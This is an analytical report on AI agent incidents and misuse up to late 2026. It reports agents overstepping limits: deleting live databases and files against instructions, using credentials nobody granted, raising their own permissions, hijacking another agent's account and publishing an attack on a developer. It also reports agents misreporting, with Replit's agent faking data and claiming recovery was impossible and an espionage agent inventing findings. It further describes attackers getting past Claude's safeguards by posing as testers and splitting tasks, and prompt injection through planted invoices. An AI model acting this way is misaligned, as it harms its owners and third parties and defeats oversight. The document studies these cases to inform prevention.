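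In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), and had repeated such instructions during a freeze on changes. The agent also produced fake data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*.

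The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. But the restore worked, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". He also promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

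### Mistakes and overridden instructions

One case from November 2026 looks like a plain mistake. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had found one wrong page number but not corrected it, and had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law.

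Claude told Baude about the deletion before he noticed it and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox, a cloud storage service, according to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he recovered all of them from Dropbox's version history. Deleting the files did not help with the page numbers, and Baude has not described any rule that Claude ignored.

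Replit's agent, by contrast, acted against an explicit instruction. It may have lost Lemkin's early instructions during a long session, but this is less likely because he repeated them.

Crane cites a clearer example from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, so it had clearly reached the model, but the agent then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's staff also admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should have enforced the instruction by limiting the agent to reading.

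The PocketOS case is harder to classify. The standing rule its agent later quoted forbade destructive *git* commands, which change a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the obvious purpose of the rule but perhaps not its wording. It also used a token that nobody had given it for this job. That makes the deletion an unsanctioned action whether or not the agent realised the volume held live data.

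### Why an agent's apology is poor evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied with a profane list of the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about the details, because some come from the chatbot itself.

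A model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, by continuing from what is in its context window. In this case, the context probably included the model's earlier commands, its rules and a question from an angry user. A model can write a plausible apology from that material regardless of what led to the deletion.

The PocketOS agent's apology also supports two different diagnoses and gives no way to choose between them. Clearer labels might have prevented the deletion if the agent mistakenly guessed that it was deleting test data, but they would not have been enough if it knew the rules and ignored them. Abdelwahab's explanation, that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, is also a conjecture.

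Replit's agent apologised for "a catastrophic error in judgment", but it was also wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data, which was much easier to check. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files through "carelessness", which suggests a human lapse of attention and does not identify the command that went wrong.

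Some of what an agent reports is still useful because people can check it. Baude could see which files were missing, and a log can show which commands an agent ran and what it had read beforehand. What a model writes while working is usually better evidence of its reasons than a later apology, but it can also mislead, as Anthropic found after its hacking tests.

### When the cause is in dispute

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had caused an outage the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Amazon published a reply the next day. In the table below, the newspaper's column comes from *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relies on four unnamed people, and the other column comes from Amazon's statement.

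| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Someone had misconfigured a role, which sets what a user or tool may do |
| How long it lasted | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What stopped working | One system that customers use | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Effect on customers | Not the main subject of the report | No customer inquiries |
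| Number of AI-related outages | At least two | One event, which it blames on user error, and no second one |

The two accounts of the December outage could both be true. Someone may have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have used it to delete the environment. Amazon rejects AI as the cause but does not deny that Kiro made the change. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is a fair point about the permissions, but an engineer with the same access might not have chosen to delete the environment.

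An Amazon spokesperson also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before every action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If so, either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the default. Both sides have reasons to favour their own version, since Amazon wants customers to trust Kiro and some employees had doubts about the company's push to use such tools, the Financial Times reports.

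There is even less agreement about what happened to the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a reality competition. In October 2026, the finished edit of a whole season disappeared about five weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. They said several hundred days of work were gone.

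The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how the broadcaster, TV4, changed its account. TV4 first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found that the "human factor" at Mastiff was to blame, "not AI".

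Lindqvist's earlier statement left open the possibility that a person using an agent had deleted the files by mistake, but TV4's final statement seems to rule that out. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Neither account comes with published evidence such as a server log, so this is not a confirmed case of damage by an agent.

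However, a disputed story can easily end up being cited as a precedent. A few weeks later, the same website covered Baude's lost notes in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* and listed the television series among earlier AI mishaps. The article qualified this with "reportedly" but left out TV4's denial.

### An attack on someone who never used the agent

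Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account proposed a small speed improvement to the library. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). According to 404 Media, the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code only because an AI agent had written it.

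The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run agents on their own machines. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to write frequent blog posts about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

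It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" agent and notes that people have posed as AI agents elsewhere. The operator also has an obvious reason to deny having asked for the post. Either way, the post publicly attacked Shambaugh, who had no say in how the agent was set up.

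If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for the attack, and the agent had wide freedom over what to publish. The operator kept it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. But the agent had permission to publish, so the isolation did not protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

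### What would have prevented the losses

For each case, one fairly simple change would probably have prevented the loss or made it trivial.

| Case | Change | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A delay before any deletion became final | Railway |
| Replit | Separate databases for development and live use | Replit |
| AWS | A role that did not allow the tool to delete a live environment | Amazon |
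| Lecture notes | Giving the agent a copy of the notes and no access to the originals | Baude |
| Television series | A working backup | Mastiff |
| Attack on the developer | Reading posts before they went online | The anonymous operator |

Narrower permissions would have helped in most of these cases. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, though he admits that Railway did not make the choice clear. Even a token limited this way might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. A token for managing the live service's domains needs access to that service, and unless Railway also restricted what the token could do there, the agent could still have deleted the volume.

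A delay before deletion would have worked whichever token the agent found. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours if a customer made them through its website, but deletions sent directly by software took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about another customer's loss of a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS lost its own. Railway extended the delay to deletions sent by software only after the PocketOS deletion.

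Replit and Amazon have since made the kind of ordinary engineering fixes that the quality-control view recommends. Masad said Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones to prevent such losses "categorically", and Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. But one company's fix does not protect another company's customers. Nine months after Replit announced its fix, a different company's agent deleted PocketOS's live data while working on a job in the staging environment.

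The PocketOS case also supports part of the growing-risk view, because the agent searched for access it lacked. An operator therefore has to consider every credential an agent could find, including old ones in forgotten files. Watching the agent closely would not have helped much, since the deletion took nine seconds. In another case, Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

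Backups limited the damage in every confirmed deletion here, though sometimes only by luck. PocketOS had relied on backups that sat on the same volume as the data. A developer named Grigorev made a similar mistake, and Claude Code deleted both his database, which held two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. Another agent, which was supposed to clear out temporary files, deleted a folder with more than 15,000 family photos belonging to a venture capitalist named Davidov. The deletion bypassed his computer's Trash, but Apple's support staff helped him recover the photos from iCloud, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

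PocketOS and Grigorev both recovered using copies they had not planned to rely on. A backup is dependable only if the agent's credentials do not give access to it and its owner has tested that it works. Backups cannot undo an attack on a person's reputation.

### The largest confirmed loss

Among these cases, PocketOS suffered the largest loss that both sides confirm. The harm was moderate: several small businesses spent a weekend without months of records, and Crane expected matching accounts to payments to take weeks. The AWS outage may have lasted 13 hours, but it affected one cost-tracking tool and apparently few customers noticed.

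PocketOS has not published a total cost. Crane mentions in his post a "$57K CMS deletion incident" involving Cursor (a CMS is software for managing a website), but he does not explain what the $57,000 covers. If an agent did erase the Swedish series, the loss was probably larger than PocketOS's, because Mastiff has no copy of the edit. At an assumed $500 a day, 300 days of lost work would cost $150,000, not counting the cost of the delay. But the raw footage survived, so the company can edit the season again.

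None of these confirmed losses was serious, but PocketOS came close to a serious one. Without Railway's emergency copies, it would have permanently lost three months of its customers' records. Larger losses may have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to publicise them. Amazon published its account of the December outage two months later, only after a newspaper had reported it.

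## What registers of incidents show

Showing which kinds of failure keep happening requires many cases, and several groups have now collected hundreds. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events up to 5 September 2026. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two older databases by what went wrong between an AI system and the people around it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 cases on the social network X in which AI systems appeared to defy or deceive their users. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines 1,213 incidents to find out how often anyone halts a harmful AI system.

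Security companies also count incidents. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) counted 188 cases without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which they wrote for Cyera, a seller of data-security software. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security has a ledger of 59 incidents. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells agent-security products, and all three companies stand to gain customers if agents look dangerous. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and give a source and a quotation for every record, so outsiders can check their choices.

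| Collection | Where the cases come from | What counts as an agent | What counts as a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures and the press | Generative AI, plus robots and vehicles that act on their own | Harm, attempted attacks and weaknesses that researchers demonstrated | 487 |
| Wang and colleagues | The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository | Any AI system that takes in information, reasons and acts for a user, including chatbots, Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot | A failure that hurt someone who used or encountered the system | 695 |
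| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Screenshots and shared chats on X, October 2025 to March 2026 | Chatbots and agents alike | Behaviour that looks more like defiance or concealment than an ordinary mistake | 698 |
| Perez | The AI Incident Database | All AI systems, of which 120 act over several steps with little supervision | Harm or near harm in which AI was central | 1,213 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Incident databases, security press and practitioners' reports | Autonomous AI systems, including robotaxis | Harm in a company's live systems with no attacker | 188 |
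| Manifold, in IT Brew | Public reports, July 2025 to September 2026 | AI agents | Harmful actions that the operator did not intend | 59 |

Adding these totals would count many cases more than once. The deleted Replit database, the PocketOS deletion and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer each appear in two of the collections, and the December 2025 Amazon outage appears in three. All three repeat the claim that Amazon's agent chose to delete the environment, although Amazon blames a misconfigured role. A case's appearance in several collections therefore doesn't show that its cause has been settled.

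### Harm and demonstrations of harm

Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm, such as the Replit deletion, from demonstrations that harm is possible. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the user never clicked anything. Kumar and colleagues list this as a demonstrated capability because nobody has documented a customer losing data that way.

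They base their main result on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. Their detailed counts show how much that share depends on the way a case became public:

| How the case became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
| A failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
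| A weakness that someone reported responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Nearly three-quarters of the records come from people who were looking for weaknesses, and in almost every case they hurt nobody. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of these records, none with realised harm. The share of records with realised harm rises to 31% if that site is excluded, and to 40% if the ten largest sources are excluded. These figures depend mostly on how many security researchers publish their work, so they don't measure the chance that an agent's failure will do harm.

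### Whether more autonomy means more harm

In the same 336 records, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants that respond to a user's requests to 54% for fully autonomous systems. This gives the growing-risk view less support than it appears to, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants are reported weaknesses or research demonstrations, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous systems are real attacks or failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the shares ranged from 34% to 45% and no longer rose steadily. The adjustment relies on very few cases at some levels, so it cannot show that autonomy makes no difference.

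Wang and colleagues compared what failures look like at different levels of autonomy. They put 453 incidents in a low-autonomy group, where the user takes part at each step, and 242 in a high-autonomy group, where the system proceeds on its own between check-ins. They identified 12 kinds of failure, and all 12 occurred in both groups but took different forms:

| Kind of failure | With low autonomy | With high autonomy |
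|---|---|---|
| Doing more than the user asked | An image tool, asked to make a student's photo look professional, lightened her skin | An agent, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen |
| An error that nobody notices | A consultancy delivered a report with invented references | A coding agent's faulty access check went out in more than 170 apps |
| Harm that nobody can repair | A chatbot's false accusation against a journalist returned three days after its removal | An agent took a stranger off a gym's waiting list and could not restore the place |

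A person can reject a bad photo, but when an agent buys eggs, the credit card is charged before the person can reject the purchase. The groups differ most clearly in failures that people saw but had no time to stop. Of these 60 cases, 54 involved high autonomy.

The result gives the quality-control view some support, since the failures of more autonomous systems have not so far required new categories. However, this partly reflects the method. Wang and colleagues built their categories from mostly low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that a collection of mostly autonomous agents might have produced different ones. Their cases also span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so some of the differences between high- and low-autonomy cases may come from better models or changes in press coverage.

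### Vehicles in the figures for agents

Perez found that harmful systems with more autonomy were stopped more often. Someone or something halted the system in 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with limited supervision. This seems reassuring because it suggests that people watch autonomous systems more closely.

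But the stop rate is poor evidence about language-model agents, because Perez's agentic systems include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 120 agentic incidents, 81 involve physical safety. Perez gives the type of system for only 30 of the 120, all of them cases where nobody had the technical means to stop the system. These were 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. If the same proportions held for all 120, about 24 would involve software agents, but the true number could be quite different because the 30 cases are not a random sample.

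A halt also often comes after the damage. Of the 241 stops Perez recorded, 209 were decisions by companies, platforms, courts or government agencies, and only 32 were automatic cut-offs. One of those decisions was Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Regulators may find it easier to stop a car than a coding agent because a company usually needs a permit to test driverless cars. California suspended one firm's permit in 2021. Perez leaves open why autonomous systems are stopped more often. He had two language models classify the incidents and settled many of their disagreements himself. He warns that autonomy was among the least reliable labels.

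Kumar and colleagues' full catalogue has the same problem. It contains 77 cases in which a system acted, no attacker was involved and someone suffered harm. Their breakdown implies that 43 of these involve robots, vehicles and other physical systems without generative AI, leaving 34 that involve generative systems. Those 34 are still enough to show a gap in safety testing. InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 agent tests, would miss all of them because every test begins with an attacker's hidden instruction.

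### Defiance and damage

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for signs that an AI system was working against its user. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X and used an inexpensive language model to narrow them down to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9, mainly on the strength of its evidence. Posts counted only if they scored at least 5, which meant that an ordinary mistake was a less likely explanation than the AI working against its user. In a trial on 52 posts, the model agreed with the joint judgement of two human experts slightly more than the experts had agreed with each other.

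Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, just reaching the threshold. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9. A high score indicates convincing evidence of strategic or secretive behaviour, so some high-scoring incidents may have caused no harm.

Several incidents fit the growing-risk view's prediction that agents will recognise a limit and cross it anyway. OpenAI's Codex noted in its written reasoning that it could only read files, then raised its own permissions and wrote one. An agent that had lost access to Discord took over another agent's account to keep posting. A Gemini agent that was only supposed to make plans reportedly started a second agent with permission to change code.

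The worst harms in the collection include deleted databases, the Amazon outage and a large transfer of cryptocurrency. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that limited capability may explain these harms better than scheming, since the agents may have misread instructions, failed to foresee consequences or not recognised a manipulative request. On this evidence, the most damaging agents were not clearly the most defiant, which favours the view that the losses so far are a quality-control problem.

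Halamish and Tokarev also found mostly crude failures. Of their 137 cases of real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code. In almost all of these, a coding agent could run commands or change a code repository and was not required to ask for confirmation before a destructive step. They consider these failures the easiest to prevent, but expect future agents to cause more hidden damage, such as false records that look real.

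Besides Cyera's commercial interest, there are other reasons to be cautious about their figures. Their three main categories add up to 218 cases, although the total is 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one category. That would not explain why their text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while their chart gives 69 and 10. In another case, 3.7 million customer records were exposed through a customer-service chatbot at Sears Home Services, an appliance-repair business. They present this as an agent failure, although they attribute it to badly configured storage or access controls.

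### Why a rising count need not mean a rising rate

The monthly number of incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X rose from 65 to 319 in five months. Their research centre's Loss of Control Observatory has since recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). Neither figure is adjusted for how many tasks agents carried out.

Suppose that people gave agents 10 million tasks in the first of those months. The 65 incidents would then amount to 6.5 per million tasks. What happened to the rate afterwards depends entirely on how much use grew:

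| Tasks in the last month (invented) | Incidents per million tasks | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 16 | More than doubled |
| 49 million | 6.5 | None |
| 100 million | 3.2 | Halved |

The count is 319 in every row. Use plausibly grew rapidly, since OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study. People may also have become more willing to post about bad experiences. If use tripled and each incident became 1.6 times as likely to appear on X, the count would rise almost fivefold with no change in how agents behaved.

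Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting all posts that seemed to describe such behaviour, credible or not. These rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about misbehaving AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But the comparison can't show whether agents became more prone to misbehave, people used them more, or users learned to post better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept all three as possible explanations.

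Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December. They conclude that the rise in cases "tracks autonomy". The jump coincided with the spread of coding agents in companies, but more agents doing more work would produce the same rise even if each agent had no more freedom than before.

### Duplicates, press coverage and silence

One event can produce dozens of reports. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, about a fifth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reduced 895 posts to 698 incidents in a similar way, and checked 14 widely shared stories by hand. They warn that their method may still have split some incidents in two and wrongly merged others.

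After duplicates are removed, records can still represent very different amounts of harm. Kumar and colleagues count a whole attack campaign as one record, however many victims it has. Under that rule, a deleted folder and a fault that affects a thousand companies could each add one to the total.

Each collection also reflects who reports the cases. Security researchers supply most of Kumar and colleagues' records. Wang and colleagues used two databases shaped by news coverage, which they expect to favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Most of the observatory's reports in 2026 came from software developers. These differences help explain why Perez's agentic incidents mostly concern physical safety, while those on X mostly concern code and files. The AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of what Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X.

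Searches miss cases even when the databases contain them. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in their collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 cases in total. The 23 cases all fitted the 12 kinds of failure already identified, so the missing cases affect the total more than the categories.

Incidents that companies keep private are harder to correct for. An employee who sees an agent destroy data at work may be unable to publish the evidence, and a company can often repair the damage without telling anyone. Cases where safeguards worked also go largely unreported, which biases the record in the opposite direction. In Manifold's ledger, the median time between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew, so recent months will look safer than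 they were until the late reports arrive. Kumar and colleagues closed their catalogue before Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

When companies disclose an incident, they often leave out the details engineers most need. Of the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger, only about 14 (24%) came with a full account of the root cause, and only about 7 (12%) with the exact model and version. Without knowing which model failed, nobody can tell whether its successor has improved.

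The registers have similar gaps. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access in any of their 487 records, or how the safeguards had performed in 390 of them. According to Wang and colleagues, neither of the databases they used records how much autonomy a system had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without these details, researchers can't use the registers to tell whether harm per run is falling or whether a fix has ended a class of failure, which are two of the best tests for deciding between the growing-risk and quality-control views.

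### The largest losses on record

None of these collections describes a mass loss caused by a language-model agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they detected no catastrophic incident. Kumar and colleagues found too little information about financial losses to analyse them, so finding the largest loss requires comparing individual cases.

The registers include deaths, and a single death counts as major harm. Wang and colleagues list a driver who died while using Tesla's Autopilot and a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a long relationship with a chatbot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a lawsuit that links an OpenAI chatbot to a murder-suicide. These cases are not evidence about agents that act through tools, because Autopilot is not a language model and the chatbot cases involve conversation.

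Two cases involving language-model agents come closer to the threshold for major harm. An agent managing a cryptocurrency project's funds sent 5.2% of all the project's tokens, worth about $270,000, to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. The token's price then fell by 60%. In the other case, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache, and attempts to recover years of photographs and client work largely failed. Either could count as major if the owners never recovered their losses, but both are far below a mass loss.

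Public records are better evidence about incidents at the top of the severity scale than about those one level below. An attack that cut off a region's power would make the news within hours, even if investigators took months to find out that an agent was responsible. But a firm that lost several hundred thousand dollars, or permanently lost its customer records, might never disclose it.

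## Attackers who use agents or take them over

Better quality control does not prevent damage when an agent's user is a criminal or a spy. It can even make deliberate attacks worse, because a more reliable agent is more useful to an attacker.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a "handful" of them.

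People chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

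Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and speed of its requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for a person. This estimate measures only effort, and a person who spends ten minutes approving a break-in still makes the most important decision. The agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check everything, which a more accurate model would have made unnecessary.

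Several security experts doubted the account. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that others could use to find the same attackers in their own systems (heise online, *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can" (TechRadar, *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). Other researchers thought that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help and were little better than decades-old hacking tools (*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*).

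The doubts about capability are much less convincing now that models can break into AISI's hardest simulated network unaided. The complaint about evidence is more convincing, because only Anthropic had the records behind the 80% to 90% estimate and its report does not name the victims.

### Spies, thieves and an activist in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, agents carried out the attacks or directed other agents, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

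| Attackers | Targets | What Anthropic says they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to leak it | Companies including a technology provider, an airline and an energy company | More than a terabyte from the technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
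| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Agents made some of these attacks very fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of the work. The Russian-speaking spies used agents to test their malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer recognised it.

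These thefts are more likely to count as serious damage than any of the accidents or test incidents. Nobody can make 300,000 identity records private again, and if even a few of the people in them suffer lasting harm, the damage is major. It is harder to tell how much the thefts depended on AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of crime existed before AI. The clearest change is that attacks need fewer skilled people. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised agents rather than for their technical skill.

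Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. It found no one misusing its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for hacking. Those models have extra safeguards, and the attackers in these cases used weaker ones.

Amazon found that a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, according to a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. The criminal didn't need advanced skills because the firewalls had weak passwords and exposed control pages.

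India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, describes something similar in an October 2026 notice in its *Advisories*. Criminals seeking money used publicly available hacking agents in a campaign against Indian organisations. The agents cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Victims that had fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days.

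The weaknesses were old, such as passwords left in program code and administrators' pages that required only one form of login, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. This supports the quality-control view's claim that familiar fixes would help. But the repeat attacks also show that agents leave little time for slow or partial repairs.

Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* points out that CERT-In did not specify any financial losses. It is therefore unclear whether the harm was serious. An official told The Indian Express that damage was relatively limited in a separate set of incidents, in which AI companies' test agents reached Indian systems.

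### Taking over someone else's agent

An attacker can also take over a victim's agent by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a company's agent processes invoices, and one invoice contains an instruction to forward all the others to an outside address. A clerk would know that a supplier cannot give such orders, but the agent may obey. Even if it obeys only once in a thousand times, an attacker can keep sending invoices until one works.

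The danger is greatest when an agent has private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can send information out. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta". The invoice agent has all three. If it read only trusted documents, an outsider couldn't give it orders. If it had no private data, it would have nothing to leak, and if it had no channel out, the data would stay inside the company. However, owners can easily overlook a channel, because any tool that contacts an outside computer may be able to send data out.

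Removing one of the three often makes the agent much less useful. An agent that answers someone's email needs all three, because it has to read private messages, read messages from strangers, and send replies. Removing one also prevents only leaks, so an injected instruction could still make an agent delete files or pay a false invoice.

Many safety tests check whether an agent will help its user harm other people. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) instead considers harm that an agent does to its owner, defined as whoever deploys the agent, gives it access and answers for what it does. This includes harm the agent causes by itself and harm it causes because an outsider manipulated it. The paper's eight categories include leaked passwords, destroyed data and hijacking, in which an attacker gains lasting control of the agent.

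This kind of harm can be hard to detect because the same action may be fine for one owner and disastrous for another. For example, emailing a company's accounts to an outside address is routine if the recipient is its auditor, but a data breach if the recipient is a thief. Zhang and Jiang's safety program blocked all 176 harmful scenarios in a test of general crimes, but only 4 of 27 injection attacks in a test that included banking and email tasks. The gap was mostly because the program's hand-written rules did not suit the tools in the second test. A general language model without those rules caught 63% of the harmful cases in the first test and 59% in the second, so harm to owners was not much harder to spot, but the model still missed 11 of the 27 attacks.

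Zhang and Jiang cite three incidents to motivate their work, but two of them were weaknesses that security researchers had demonstrated in Slack's AI assistant and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Anthropic's September report describes a clearer case of real harm. Russian-speaking criminals planted instructions in an AI supplier's automated testing system, which exposed its credentials, including keys that let software use several AI companies' models at the supplier's expense. The criminals used the stolen keys to run further attacks, and a follow-on campaign targeted about 30 AI companies in four days. They hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but did not.

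Other attackers are looking for such keys. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, runs decoy servers to see what attackers try to steal. It first saw them hunting for AI keys in May 2026 and had recorded 1,756 attempts by November, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). These are still a small share of all attempts to steal credentials, since the decoys recorded about 99,000 in October alone.

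### More flaws, and a steady share exploited

Figures on software flaws offer some reassurance. Each publicly listed flaw gets an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports a second count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of this year's surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Yet VulnCheck's mid-year analysis, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), puts the number of flaws seen in attacks at only about 1.4% of the number of CVEs published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

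The 1.4% compares the number of flaws that attackers newly exploited with the number newly listed in the same period. If the share stays the same while listings double, the number of exploited flaws doubles as well. Three separate counts of exploited flaws have already passed their totals for 2025:

| Who counted | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
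| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 245 | 283 by autumn |

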